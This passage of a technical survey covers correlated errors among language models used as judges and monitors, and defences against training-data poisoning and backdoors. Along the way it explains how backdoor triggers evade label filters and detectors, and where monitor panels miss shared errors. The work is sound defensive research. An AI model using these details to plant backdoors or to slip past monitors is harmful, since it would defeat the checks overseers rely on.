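Software engineers faced the same question decades ago with N-version programming, in which several teams write the same program from one specification and a voter compares the outputs as the programs run. The Airbus A310 used two programs to control its slats and flaps, and the system disconnected if their outputs differed by more than a set threshold. On Swedish railways, a conflict between two programs turned the signals red. If the programs fail independently, the chance that all $N$ fail together is roughly one program's failure rate raised to the power $N$.

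Knight and Leveson's *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986) tested whether separately written versions of a program fail independently. Students at two universities wrote 27 versions of a simple anti-missile program, with instructions not to discuss the work. Each version had to pass 200 random acceptance tests. Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 versions on a million random cases and compared 241 results per case with those of a trusted reference program.

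Six of the 27 versions never failed, and 23 were right on more than 99.9% of the cases. Yet on some cases, as many as eight failed together. If every version had failed independently on 1% of cases, a higher rate than any of them actually had, the chance of eight failing together even once in a million tests would have been roughly 1 in 5,000.

The likely explanation is that some parts of a problem are hard for everyone. When Knight and Leveson asked the programmers which parts had given them the most trouble, they gave surprisingly similar answers. Knight and Leveson concluded that engineers should use the technique with care and include dependent errors in any estimate of its reliability.

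Some supporters of N-version programming attacked the experiment, and in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, Knight and Leveson accused them of misrepresenting it. The experiment used one small program, written mostly by students, so it can't settle how often programs by professional teams fail together, but it does show that nobody should assume programs fail independently just because people wrote them separately.

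Butler and Finelli argue in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that no experiment could justify the assumption of independent failures for extremely reliable software. Such programs fail too rarely for any practical test to show whether their failures coincide.

### Correlated errors in language models

Language models fail often enough for their shared errors to be measured, and there is much more evidence that these errors are not independent. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* measured how often two models choose the same wrong answer when both are wrong. Across 71 models and 14,042 four-option questions, they did so 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if they were picking wrong answers at random. Across 349 models on a second set of questions, most with ten options, the figures were 42% and 13%.

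After the analysis controlled for the models' accuracy and other features, sharing a developer raised these rates by only 2 percentage points on the first set and 7 on the second. On the first set, an increase of one standard deviation in either model's accuracy had a larger effect, adding about 5 points.

Correlation also distorts grading. If one model's answers are the answer key for another's, every identical mistake counts as correct. The study found that judges overrated models weaker than themselves.

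In the Colombian law test, where a vote among 15 models scored below the best single one, the models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* concludes that polling models does not make them more reliable. But its counts also show that disagreement could flag most of the vote's errors. The vote was wrong on 48 of the 305 multiple-choice questions, and on 43 of those at least one model had the right answer. An alarm that went off whenever any model dissented would catch at least those 43 errors (90%). It would also flag 162 of the 257 questions that the vote got right, a false alarm rate of 63%, so somebody would have to check about two thirds of all the questions.

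For a larger panel, the average error correlation $\bar\rho$ between pairs gives an effective number of independent votes:

$$n_{\text{eff}}=\frac{k}{1+(k-1)\bar\rho},$$

where $k$ is the number of members. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, applied this to nine language models from seven families. The models had to decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. The average correlation was 0.39, which makes nine models worth 2.2 independent votes, and no number of similar models would be worth more than 2.6. The panel scored 72.0% and its best member 71.8%, while a simulation with independent errors predicted about 94%. Cleverer ways of weighting the votes closed at most 11% of that gap, even with access to the correct answers.

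Kohli's counts show how often comparing models would miss a shared error. All nine models were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, though we would expect fewer than one such item if their errors were independent. On 29 of the 51, they all gave the same wrong label, so no comparison between them could have detected the error. On the other 22, they were split between two wrong labels, and a monitor would have flagged those items. When all nine models agreed, they were right 90.9% of the time.

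These figures may overstate the problem, because the correct label was whatever most of 100 human annotators chose, and a third of the items were drawn from those that divided the annotators most. Some of the models' shared errors may therefore be reasonable readings of an ambiguous sentence. On a different task with two possible labels, the panel scored 88.7%, but it was still worth only about 2.5 votes and did worse than its best member.

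Averages over pairs can also hide how often a whole group fails. *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (2026) measured how often 67 models are all wrong at once, errors that no way of choosing among their answers can avoid. On open-ended mathematics, code and science questions, estimates based on pairwise correlation were too low by a factor of 2.5 to 8.3. The rate was close to zero on multiple-choice questions, even when the same science questions were used in both formats. Among 67 models, at least one will often pick the right option by luck, so multiple-choice tests can make a panel look safer than it would be in use.

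### Panels of AI reviewers

Most of this evidence comes from short questions. Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Second Opinions or Echoes?*, tested a more realistic task, reviewing research papers. They had up to eight language models from different families review 1,404 submissions to six machine-learning conferences, then compared the results with the recorded human reviews and decisions. A single model's scores agreed with human reviewers about as well as another human's did. But eight models together did only as well as 2.4 to 3.0 humans, and their scoring errors were two to four times as correlated as the humans'. Even when pooled, the models' reviews missed 33% to 47% of the weaknesses human reviewers had raised.

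The models' scores moved together through the authors' rebuttal, the discussion and the final decision, and discussion did not remove their shared errors. Wei and colleagues tried six remedies, including more varied models and instructions that discouraged conformity, but no remedy both restored independent judgement and improved the panel's scores. The shared errors also affected the models that made the final decision. According to Newsroom America's *When eight AI reviewers agree on the wrong answer* (2026), all nine of those models disagreed with the conference's real decision on 11.2% of submissions when they read AI reviews, and on 5.8% when they read human ones.

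The models are measured here against human judgement, which is often inconsistent in peer review, so some of their departures from it may have been improvements. Either way, a monitor can take the simple precaution of recording each member's output before that member can read the others', because discussion removes disagreement whether or not it removes errors.

### Is it only that some questions are hard?

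Two models can share errors because they learned the same mistake or because some questions are harder. Zinner (2026), in *When Do Diverse Models Fail Together?*, argues that difficulty accounts for most shared errors. On 27,842 questions, the typical agreement between models, adjusted for chance, was 0.498. Once a statistical model accounted for each question's estimated difficulty, the typical remaining correlation was −0.018. A second test, with ten current models, found a small positive correlation of 0.068 between model families.

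Kohli reached nearly the opposite conclusion, finding that difficulty explained only 7% to 34% of the gap between the real panels and independent ones. Kohli counted an item as hard if human annotators disagreed about it, whereas Zinner used an item-response model, which infers difficulty from the language models' own answers. If every model has learned the same false fact, a question about it will look hard by Zinner's measure, and adjusting for difficulty will remove the shared error that a security analyst wants to find. Zinner's working paper is therefore weaker evidence against shared misconceptions than its headline number suggests, but it still fairly warns that raw agreement between models does not prove they have a common flaw.

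A shared error raises no alarm whatever its cause, so the cause doesn't affect coverage, though it does affect the remedy. New training data might correct a false fact that several models have learned, but it may do little to fix errors caused by a blurred photograph.

### Does pairing different families help?

Operators often choose a checking model from another developer, hoping it will make different errors. Gorbett and colleagues tested this with the 15 models described earlier, which came from five families. Most of the comparisons used probes, which are small classifiers trained on labelled claims to read a verdict from a model's internal activations.

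With one type of probe, pairing models from different families lowered the average error correlation from 0.36 to 0.26 and the share of false claims that both models accepted from 9.8% to 8.9%. With the other type, the correlation fell from 0.42 to 0.35, but the share of false claims that both accepted rose slightly, from 8.4% to 8.9%. That share ranged from 0.5% to 29% across individual pairs, so an operator would learn far more from testing a particular pair than from knowing who made the models.

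The formula for shared errors explains why the gain is so small. In these tests, about half of the shared errors came from the first term, $p_1p_2$, which depends only on accuracy. Lowering the correlation doesn't reduce that half, and a less accurate partner can cancel the gain. Probes shared fewer errors than the models' ordinary answers mainly because the probes were more accurate. With the first type of probe, the $p_1p_2$ term fell from 9.3% to 5.4%, while the correlation term barely changed, from 4.0% to 3.7%.

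Coverage averaged 43% with one type of probe and 39% with the other. It was much lower with the models' ordinary yes-or-no answers, partly because the models were strongly biased towards "yes". Median coverage with those answers was 1%, 3% and 16% on three of the datasets, so a monitor built on them would have missed almost all of the better model's errors on two of the three.

### A lower bound without labels

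Deployed models usually run on unlabeled data, so their shared errors can't be counted directly. Gorbett and colleagues count some of them by giving each model two claims of which exactly one must be true, for instance that 61 is less than 72 and that 61 is more than 72. A model that accepts both claims is wrong about one of them. If two models both accept both claims, they have made the same error, which can be counted without knowing which claim is false. The share of claim pairs on which this happens is a lower bound on the rate of shared errors.

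For example, suppose two models judge 100 such pairs and both accept the false claim in 10 of them. In 6 of those 10, both models also accept the true claim. The shared error rate is 10%, and the test shows without labels that it is at least 6%. In the other 4 pairs, at least one model accepted the false claim and rejected the true one. That model's answers are consistent, so they can't be distinguished from correct ones using the outputs alone.

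The proportion of shared errors that the bound captures depends on the kind of mistake. After Gorbett and colleagues corrected for the models' lean towards "yes", the bound accounted for 30% to 78% of the shared errors in ordinary answers, depending on the dataset. For probes the range was 5% to 77%. Models that have learned to give consistent answers to opposite claims rarely contradict themselves, so the bound can be close to zero even when they share many errors.

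There is no useful upper bound to match the lower one. Gorbett and colleagues prove that, without labels or further assumptions, the highest shared error rate consistent with the outputs is the rate at which both models accept the same claim, as if every such agreement were a mistake. The lower bound fails if someone mistakenly writes a pair in which both claims are true, because two models that correctly accept both would count as wrong.

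They also tried to identify which agreements were wrong. Among claims that both models accepted, a classifier trained on both models' activations separated false claims from true ones with an AUROC of 0.82 on familiar data but only 0.64 to 0.66 on new datasets. A classifier that used only one model's activations did as well. A simpler score, based on how close the less certain probe came to changing its verdict, reached 0.71 or 0.77 depending on the probe, and needed no labels beyond those used to train the probes. Reviewers checked the 10% of agreed claims that this score ranked as most doubtful and found that 23% were false, compared with 10% in a random sample. An operator with access to the models' activations can therefore find some of the errors that agreement hides, and might spend part of the review budget on inputs that raised no alarm.

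### Where a second model does help

Correlated errors reduce the value of comparison without removing it. Gorbett and Jana (2026), in *Cross-Model Disagreement as a Label-Free Correctness Signal*, used a second language model to detect errors in the first. The second model does not write an answer of its own. It reads the first model's answer, and the score measures how improbable it finds the words:

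$$\mathrm{CMP}=\exp\Big(-\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\log p_v(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})\Big).$$

Here $x$ is the question, $y_t$ is token $t$ of the first model's answer, $T$ is the answer's length, and $p_v$ is the probability the second model assigns to $y_t$ given the question and the earlier tokens. In one example, the first model wrongly gave 1942 as the year the United States entered the Second World War. Its own uncertainty was too low to reveal the error, but the second model assigned "1942" a low probability.

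On MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test, the score had a mean AUROC of 0.73, compared with 0.59 for the first model's own entropy, and its AUROC was higher for 12 of 15 pairs of models. In the best case, with two models of the same size from different families, it raised the AUROC from 0.50 to 0.90. Earlier, ensembles that differed only in their random starts added little to one model's own confidence. The MMLU pairs mostly came from different families, which may be why they added more.

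The advantage did not hold on TriviaQA, a test of factual recall, where Llama-3-8B's own entropy predicted its errors with an AUROC of 0.86, compared with 0.77 for the score from a second model, Qwen-7B. A related score, based on the second model's uncertainty about each token, reached 0.88. The gains on school mathematics problems were modest. All the models had 8 billion parameters or fewer. More accurate models tend to share more errors, so today's strongest models may not be as good at detecting each other's mistakes.

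An AUROC of 0.73 may still be enough when errors are common. If the scores for correct and incorrect outputs follow bell curves of equal width, a threshold that flags 5% of correct outputs would catch about 22% of the errors. For a model that is wrong 40% of the time, as some in this study were, about three in four alarms would be real. If only one input in 1,000 were bad, fewer than one in 200 alarms would be real.

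Another way to use the differences between models is to pool what they find, and this has produced better results. Litvak (2026), in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers. The best single system found 71, and all the systems together found 93. In *Benchmarking Agentic Review Systems* (2026), the best model caught 71.6% of the planted errors, and all the models together caught 83.3%.

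Wei and colleagues' panel missed at least a third of the weaknesses that humans had raised, but the two results may differ because the tasks did. A planted error is usually a specific mistake that one careful reader can point to, whereas a human reviewer's complaint may be a judgement about whether the work matters. Pooling also keeps findings that only one model made, which a vote would discard, but it keeps every model's false alarms too, and Litvak did not measure those. All seven errors that no system found were omissions, where Litvak had deleted information from a paper instead of inserting a mistake.

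## Finding poisoned examples in training data

A defender who has the training data can test whether the models differ and also look for the examples that cause the difference. Methods for finding these examples first targeted accidental labelling errors and spam, and neither of the two early filters below was designed for backdoors.

### Two early filters

*Identifying Mislabeled Training Data* (Brodley and Friedl, 1999) describes a way to remove examples that were mislabeled by accident, for instance through typing errors. The method splits the data into several parts and sets one aside. It trains several different learning algorithms on the rest, uses each resulting classifier to label the part set aside, and repeats this for every other part. A majority filter discards an example if more than half of the classifiers give it a label different from its original one, and a consensus filter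 discards it only if all of them do.

Suppose three classifiers each wrongly reject 10% of the correctly labeled examples and accept 20% of the mislabeled ones. If their errors are independent, a majority filter discards 2.8% of the good examples and keeps 10.4% of the bad ones. A consensus filter discards only 0.1% of the good examples but keeps 48.8% of the bad ones. Brodley and Friedl therefore recommend a consensus filter when data are scarce and a majority filter when they are plentiful. Filtering significantly improved accuracy on five datasets when up to 30% of the labels were wrong. But if all the classifiers make the same errors, a majority filter does no better than a single classifier.

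They also warned that a correct example can look mislabelled because it is an exception to the general rule. Consensus gives some protection, since one of the algorithms may learn the exception.

In *Exploiting Machine Learning to Subvert Your Spam Filter*, Nelson, Barreno and colleagues (2008) deliberately poisoned the training data of SpamBayes, a filter that learns from its users' email, with spam that contained an entire dictionary. After training on these messages, the filter treated ordinary words as signs of spam and blocked legitimate email. Attack messages making up 1% of a 10,000-message training set were enough to make the filter useless.

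Their defence, Reject On Negative Impact, trains two models that differ only in whether one suspect message has a weight of one (included) or zero (left out). It draws 20 training messages and 50 test messages, compares the two models' test errors, and averages the difference over five draws. Each dictionary attack message reduced the number of legitimate emails classified correctly by at least 6.8 on average, while none of 120 ordinary spam messages reduced it by more than 4.4. A threshold between those numbers caught every attack message with no false alarms.

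The defence failed against a more focused attack, in which the spam contains words from a particular email that the attacker wants blocked, such as a competitor's bid. That email has not arrived yet, so testing on existing messages may not reveal the damage.

### Why backdoors pass both filters

A backdoor also does its damage on inputs that the defender doesn't have. In *Rethinking Backdoor Attacks*, Khaddaj, Leclerc and colleagues (2023) tested eight backdoor attacks on CIFAR-10, a dataset of small photographs, poisoning between 1.5% and 10% of them. Accuracy on clean pictures stayed between 86.2% and 87.1%, while accuracy on pictures with the trigger fell as low as 10.7%. A test of negative impact on the clean pictures would have had no damage to measure. Such a test also evaluates one example at a time, and removing one poisoned picture out of hundreds leaves the backdoor in place.

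The label filter fails because its classifiers learn the backdoor too. If the supplier's yellow squares are spread through the whole dataset, every classifier trains on some of them and then accepts "speed limit" as the right label for the others. Brodley and Friedl warned more generally that if one process labelled all the data, a model can score well on held-out examples by fitting that process's systematic errors. In a clean-label attack, the attacker alters pictures that already belong to the target class and leaves their labels alone, so the filter has no wrong labels to find.

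### Retraining on many subsets

Khaddaj and colleagues look for groups of examples instead. Their method has five steps:

1. Train many models, each on a random half of the data.
2. For each training example $z$, record how strongly each model favours $z$'s label over the alternatives. This number is the margin.
3. Fit a linear formula that predicts the margin on $z$ from the list of examples in the model's training subset. The coefficient $W_{zi}$ estimates how much including example $i$ raises the margin on $z$.
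4. Search for a group of examples that raise one another's margins much more than the rest of the data does.
5. Remove the most suspicious examples and train a new model on what remains.

For a group $G$ in a dataset of $n$ examples, the quantity to maximise in step 4 is

$$\frac{1}{|G|}\sum_{z\in G}\Big(\frac{1}{|G|}\sum_{i\in G}W_{zi}-\frac{1}{n-|G|}\sum_{i\notin G}W_{zi}\Big).$$

This should work, for example, when an attacker adds pictures of stop signs with a yellow square and labels them "speed limit." A model that has never trained on such a picture will give that label a low probability, and each one added to its training subset raises the probability. Ordinary stop signs don't raise it. The poisoned pictures therefore have large coefficients for one another.

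There are too many possible groups to check them all, so the search starts with a random group and repeatedly swaps an example in it for one outside it, choosing the swap that most improves the total. It repeats this process 1,000 times for each of several group sizes, and examples that often end up in the final group get a high score. Khaddaj and colleagues prove that the best group is exactly the set of poisoned examples if the linear formula is accurate enough and the trigger is the strongest feature of its size in the data. Their proof does not cover the approximate search.

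The scores had an AUROC of 0.91 to 0.96 for six of the attacks and 0.74 and 0.80 for the other two. Removing the highest-scoring 10% of pictures (20% in one case) still defeated all eight attacks. Retrained models classified 83% to 85% of the triggered pictures correctly, and clean accuracy fell by 1.6 to 3.3 points. However, the method discards many clean pictures. With 1.5% poison, 750 of the 50,000 pictures are poisoned, so removing 5,000 discards at least 4,250 clean ones, a false alarm rate of at least 8.6%.

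The larger drawback is the amount of computing required. Each experiment used 100,000 models, which would take a single machine 69 days at one minute per model. That may be possible for small image classifiers, but it is infeasible for a large language model. Someone who only needs safe predictions can instead train models on separate data and have them vote, which tolerates some poisoned examples but doesn't identify them.

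### How large the subsets should be

If 100 of 50,000 examples are poisoned, the earlier formula $(1-q)^k$ with $k=100$ gives the chance that a random subset contains none of them.

| Share of data kept | Examples kept | Chance of missing all the poison | Typical number of poisoned examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 500 | 0.37 | 0 to 2 |
| 2% | 1,000 | 0.13 | 1 to 3 |
| 10% | 5,000 | 0.00003 | 7 to 13 |
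| 50% | 25,000 | Effectively zero | 45 to 55 |

Only the smallest subsets would give a defender many clean models to compare, but 500 photographs are too few to train a good classifier. A poor classifier's predictions will differ from the others' for many harmless reasons.

Subset retraining can work without any clean models, but the number of poisoned examples must vary across subsets within a range where one more still strengthens the backdoor. If 30 are enough to plant the backdoor fully, every model trained on half the data will have it, and the coefficients between poisoned examples will be close to zero.

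This happened in one experiment, with 5% poison. Each half-size subset contained about 1,250 poisoned pictures, and adding more no longer changed the models' outputs. Khaddaj and colleagues used the true list of poisoned examples to check how well the trigger's estimated strength separated them from clean ones, and got an AUROC of only 0.61. The AUROC rose to 0.99 when each subset held 30% of the training data. Subsets of 50% had worked for another attack with 5% poison, so the right size doesn't depend only on the amount of poison. A defender has no true list to check against and would have to try several sizes, training a new set of models for each.

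Very small amounts of poison are hard to detect. Only a few coefficients link ten poisoned pictures, each with some estimation error, and a dataset of 50,000 is likely to contain many natural groups of ten similar pictures that also support one another. Khaddaj and colleagues mention earlier work in which about 100 poisoned examples, a tiny share of the data, were enough to attack models trained on web-scale datasets.

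### Teaching a model the backdoor

The opposite tactic is to train one model to learn the backdoor as thoroughly as possible, then use it to pick out the poison. It relies on the fact that networks usually learn a trigger faster than the real task, since a fixed yellow square is a simpler clue than the shape of a sign. Zhao and Wressnegger (2025), in *Two Sides of the Same Coin*, built a method called HARVEY on this idea:

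1. Train an ordinary model briefly on all the data. Treat the half of the examples with the lowest loss as suspects.
2. Start a new model and train it on the suspects. Then make it unlearn the other examples by adjusting the parameters to raise their loss, which amounts to giving them a small negative weight.
3. Use this model to sort the whole dataset again, treating an example as a suspect if the model gives its label a probability above one half. Train further on the half of the suspects with the lowest loss, and repeat for 20 rounds.
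4. By now the model also accepts many clean pictures from the attacker's target class. Use the version from the first round, which is still fairly good at the real task, to find these pictures and put them back.
5. Train the final model on everything that is no longer a suspect.

The experiments with HARVEY used six attacks on CIFAR-10, the traffic-sign dataset GTSRB, and Tiny ImageNet, which has 200 classes of small photographs. Most of the attacks poisoned 10% of the data. HARVEY found between 97.3% and 100% of the poisoned examples. In the main comparison, triggers worked on the final models at most 1.8% of the time.

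It also discarded a good deal of clean data. On CIFAR-10, between 50% and 83% of the flagged pictures were poisoned, and the false alarm rate was 2.3% to 11.1%. At the upper end, the method threw away about 5,000 clean pictures, as many as CIFAR-10 has in a whole class. Even so, with the larger of two networks, average accuracy was 93.6%, compared with 93.7% for the undefended models. The process took 0.95 hours, compared with 0.52 for ordinary training, so it takes far less time than subset retraining.

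Another group's comparison suggests more caution about the general tactic. In *SCR*, Yang, Huang and colleagues (2026) tested nine detectors on up to twelve attacks, with 0.1% to 5% of the data poisoned. They did not test HARVEY, but they did test confusion training, an older method that adds deliberately mislabelled clean examples during training so that the model struggles to learn the real task but can still learn a backdoor. On CIFAR-10, confusion training found all the poison in four attacks and none in two others. It also missed all the poison in three attacks on CIFAR-100, a version with 100 classes, and in one on Tiny ImageNet. If a model doesn't learn a backdoor better than the real task, it gives no useful signal for detecting that backdoor.

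### Several models too simple for the real task

A network can also be too small to learn the real task well but large enough to memorise a trigger. *Variance-Based Defense Against Blended Backdoor Attacks* (Aseervatham, Kerzazi and Bennani, 2025) trains three such networks, each with one or two layers of image filters. For each network and class, the method treats the 20 examples that the network classifies correctly with the most confidence as suspects. It then finds pixels that strongly affect the network's output and vary little between those pictures, as a fixed trigger's pixels would. If pasting these pixels onto pictures from other classes changes their predicted class, the method treats the pattern as a trigger and uses a separate classifier to search the dataset for it.

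Aseervatham and colleagues propose a majority vote, in which a class counts as poisoned if more than half of the networks find a trigger for it. But in their experiments, they counted a class as poisoned if even one network found a trigger, because they wanted to miss fewer attacks. The published results measure this more sensitive rule, which has more opportunities for false alarms, so we can't tell from them how well the majority vote would work.

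The $F_1$ score is high only if a method finds most of the poisoned examples and most of the examples it flags are poisoned. With 10% of the data poisoned and an opaque trigger aimed at one class, $F_1$ averaged 99% on both CIFAR-10 and Tiny ImageNet. It fell to 93% and 83% respectively when the trigger was 90% transparent. When the attacker poisoned every class with an opaque trigger, $F_1$ was 94% on CIFAR-10 and 67% on Tiny ImageNet. With a 90% transparent trigger in every class, the method found nothing on Tiny ImageNet. The method is designed for fixed patterns, so a trigger that changes from picture to picture could evade it.

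### Detection and false alarms compared

The best recent results come from Yang and colleagues' own detector, SCR, which needs about 30 trusted clean examples per class. It approximates each picture's internal features with a blend of features from trusted pictures in the same class. If many pictures in a class differ from their blends in the same way, SCR flags them. SCR uses a single trained model rather than comparing models, but it is a useful benchmark for the other detectors.

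| Method | Data | Share poisoned | Poison found | False alarm rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Negative impact (Nelson and colleagues) | Email, dictionary attack | One suspect added to 20 messages | 100% | 0 of 120 |
| Subset retraining (Khaddaj and colleagues) | CIFAR-10 | 1.5% to 10% | AUROC 0.74 to 0.96 | At least 8.6% with 1.5% poison |
| HARVEY (Zhao and Wressnegger) | CIFAR-10 | 5% to 10% | 98.5% to 100% | 2.3% to 11.1% |
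| HARVEY | Tiny ImageNet | 0.5% to 10% | 99.0% to 100% | 0.05% to 1.3% |
| Three simple models (Aseervatham and colleagues) | CIFAR-10 and Tiny ImageNet | 10% | $F_1$ of 0% to nearly 100% | Included in $F_1$ |
| SCR (Yang and colleagues) | CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and Tiny ImageNet | 0.1% to 5% | 98.2% to 100% | 0.01% to 5.9% |

These rows can't be ranked fairly because the attacks, networks and poisoning rates differ. False alarm rates also matter more when poison is rare. In one CIFAR-10 test with 1% poison, SCR found 491 of the 500 poisoned pictures, but its false alarm rate of 1.02% meant that it also flagged about 505 clean ones, roughly half of everything it flagged. Deleting all the flagged pictures would lose little clean data, but someone trying to prove that a supplier tampered with the data would have to inspect about a thousand pictures.

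### Clean examples that look poisoned

Several detectors work poorly when some classes are rare. Lin, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *RPP*, tested three of them on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, after making nine of the ten digits rarer than the tenth. When the common digit was twice as frequent as each of the others, the detectors found 62%, 88% and 99% of the poison. At 100 to 1, one detector found all the poison but also flagged 84% of the clean examples. At 200 to 1, none found more than 0.1% of the poison. The imbalance also made the attack succeed more often with the same number of poisoned examples.

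Rare examples should also be a problem for subset retraining, which those detectors don't use. Khaddaj and colleagues use a rare breed of dog to illustrate a strong feature, because adding one picture of it to the training set quickly improves accuracy on that breed. A few clean pictures of the breed will therefore support one another, much as poisoned pictures do. If the defender deletes them, the defence will introduce a bias by making the model worse at recognising the breed.

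Clean examples that are easy to learn are a bigger concern for HARVEY. Zhao and Wressnegger tested this by replacing part of the clean data with many copies of a single picture. Triggers worked at most 2.6% of the time, but accuracy fell to between 88% and 92%, partly because the copies had replaced more varied data. A harder test would be to make the poison slow to learn. If most of it had a high loss after the first step, HARVEY would begin by unlearning the examples it is meant to find.

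Some triggers also look like ordinary features. Khaddaj and colleagues pasted hats onto pictures of cats in ImageNet without changing the labels. After training, adding a hat to a picture of something else pushed the model towards "cat". They also found that a tennis ball could act as a trigger in a model trained on the unmodified dataset, because of the pictures in its "tennis ball" class.

Any detector therefore has to assume something about the attack. Khaddaj and colleagues assume that the trigger is the strongest feature, pointing out that any stronger feature would make a better backdoor. The assumption is reasonable if the aim is a model that nobody can manipulate, whether or not anyone has tried, but it doesn't help much in deciding whether the supplier did anything wrong.

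### How far to trust the published numbers

*SoK* (Abad, Krček and colleagues, 2025) reviews how researchers test backdoor defences, covering 183 papers from leading conferences. About 73% of the defences relied on tests with MNIST or CIFAR-10, and only about 20% of the papers used the full ImageNet. 58% considered an adaptive attacker, who knows the defence and designs the attack against it, and about 5% reported running time.

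They then ran 15 defences themselves in more than 3,000 experiments. On ImageNet, only Metasift stopped the attacks while keeping accuracy high, at roughly 66% to 80%. On CIFAR-100, it reduced average accuracy to between 9% and 13%, so success on a harder dataset didn't guarantee success on an easier one. When they repeated one experiment ten times with 0.5% poison, the attack's success rate varied considerably for more than half of the defences. Many defences also lowered accuracy when there was no attack.

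Abad and colleagues tested only images, and they used each defence's default settings, which they acknowledge probably made some defences look worse than they could be. But a defender who doesn't know whether there is an attack cannot tune the settings to it, so results with the defaults may be closer to real use than the carefully tuned results in the original papers.

Results for SCAn, an older detector, show how much test conditions matter. In Aseervatham and colleagues' comparison, it had an average $F_1$ of 99.6% against opaque triggers on CIFAR-10 with 10% poison in a single target class. Yang and colleagues tested it against the same type of attack on the same dataset, but with 1% poison. It failed to identify the poisoned class, even though it had three times as many trusted clean examples.

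The evidence for subset retraining is thin, since all of its backdoor detection results come from small networks on CIFAR-10. HARVEY has been tested more widely, including on clean data, for running time and against one adaptive attack, but its reported detection rates come mostly from data with 10% poison, and an attacker would usually need much less. SCR has results at more realistic poisoning rates and correctly flagged nothing in three clean datasets. However, it assumes a single target class, and its results come from the people who designed it.

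A defender can get a more relevant estimate by planting a known trigger in a copy of the data, at the lowest rate that still produces a working backdoor, and counting how many of the altered examples the detector finds. The test also gives a false alarm rate for that dataset, as long as someone inspects the other flagged examples and finds most of them harmless. It provides little evidence about triggers unlike the planted one, so it helps to test several kinds, including at least one that looks like an ordinary part of the picture.

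## Voting across models trained on separate data

A defender who only needs safe predictions may not have to find the poisoned examples at all. If each example can reach only one of many models, a few poisoned examples can change only a few votes, and a large majority will survive them. Levine and Feizi (2020), in *Deep Partition Aggregation*, built a method on this idea. It comes with a certificate, which is a proof that a prediction cannot change unless the attacker alters more than a stated number of training examples. The method has four steps:

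1. Compute a hash of each training example, a number that depends on that example and nothing else. For images, Levine and Feizi simply added up the pixel values.
2. Divide the hash by $k$, the number of parts, and use the remainder to choose the example's part.
3. Train one model on each part.
4. Run all $k$ models on a new input and output the class with the most votes, breaking ties by a fixed rule.

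The defender assigns examples to parts by hash because assigning them in rotation would let an attacker insert one at the start and shift all the others into different parts. Training also has to be repeatable, so that the same part always produces the same model. Levine and Feizi therefore sorted the examples in each part and fixed the random seed. They used a different seed for each part, which made the models' outputs less correlated.

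### Why a few examples cannot change the result

Suppose class A wins with $n_A$ votes and class B comes second with $n_B$.

1. Inserting or deleting one training example changes the contents of one part.
2. The other $k-1$ parts stay the same, so their models and those models' votes do too.
3. At worst, the affected model switches its vote from A to B, which shrinks A's lead by two.
4. After $r$ insertions or deletions, the lead has shrunk by at most $2r$, and A still wins if any of it is left.

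The largest number of changes that A is certain to survive is therefore

$$\left\lfloor\frac{n_A-n_B-t}{2}\right\rfloor,$$

where $t$ is 1 if a tie would go to B and 0 if it would go to A, and the brackets mean rounding down. With more than two classes, the defender computes this for every rival and takes the smallest result.

For example, 50 sign readers might cast 32 votes for "stop", 14 for "speed limit" and 4 for other signs. If eight of them switched from "stop" to "speed limit", "stop" would still win by 24 to 22, but a ninth switch would tie the vote at 23. The certificate is therefore 8, or 9 if ties go to "stop". Altering a photograph counts as two changes, because it amounts to deleting the old version and inserting a new one, possibly in another part, so a certificate of 8 covers eight added photographs but only four altered ones.

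The proof also applies to removing photographs. If the dataset already contains up to eight planted photographs, taking them out would not change the answer, so the defender doesn't need to start with a clean dataset. The proof covers backdoors too, since a stop sign with a yellow note on it is an input with its own vote count, like any other. But the proof doesn't show that the answer is right, because models trained on entirely clean parts can still share an error.

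### The vote gap as a warning

The same count can flag individual predictions as suspicious. If the models vote 46 to 2 on an ordinary stop sign and 25 to 23 on one with a yellow note, one planted photograph could have decided the second vote. The scores described earlier measure disagreement in bits or shares of votes, whereas this count measures it in poisoned examples. An operator who thinks an attacker could have planted three poisoned examples can flag every prediction with a certificate below 3.

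Many of those alarms would be false. *Improved Certified Defenses against Data Poisoning with (Deterministic) Finite Aggregation* (Wang, Levine and Feizi, 2022) reports results for 50 models trained on parts of CIFAR-10. The vote was correct on 70.2% of clean test images. It was both correct and certified against three changes on 63.2% of the images, and against ten changes on 46.4%. A threshold of 3 would therefore flag about a tenth of the correct predictions, and a threshold of 10 about a third.

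A wide gap in votes is reassuring only if the attacker can doctor few photographs. Sixty doctored photographs scattered at random would reach about 35 of the 50 parts of the training data. If one photograph were enough to corrupt a model, the wrong answer would win by a wide margin and would not be flagged.

### Results on images, and the cost in accuracy

Levine and Feizi tested the method on handwritten digits (MNIST), small photographs (CIFAR-10) and German traffic signs (GTSRB). The median certificate in the table is the number of insertions or deletions at which half of the test images are still correctly classified and certified.

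| Data | Parts | Images per part | Average accuracy of one model | Accuracy of the vote | Median certificate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 1,200 | 50 | 77.0% | 95.9% | 448 |
| MNIST | 3,000 | 20 | 49.5% | 93.4% | 509 |
| CIFAR-10 | 50 | 1,000 | 56.4% | 70.2% | 9 |
| CIFAR-10 | 250 | 200 | 35.2% | 55.7% | 5 |
| CIFAR-10 | 1,000 | 50 | 23.2% | 44.5% | None |
| GTSRB | 50 | 784 | 73.9% | 89.2% | 20 |
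| GTSRB | 100 | 392 | 35.6% | 55.9% | 4 |

Splitting the data into more parts allows a larger certificate, because the certificate can never exceed half the number of models. But it also leaves each model with less data, and weaker models scatter their votes, which narrows the gap between the top two classes. Digits are simple enough that more parts still raise the certificate, even with 20 images per model. With photographs, going from 50 parts to 250 lowers both the accuracy and the certificate.

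Even in the best CIFAR-10 result, the vote is more than 20 points less accurate than the undefended networks in the HARVEY experiments, which scored about 93.7%. It protects against nine planted images in 50,000, while most of the detection experiments described earlier planted at least 50.

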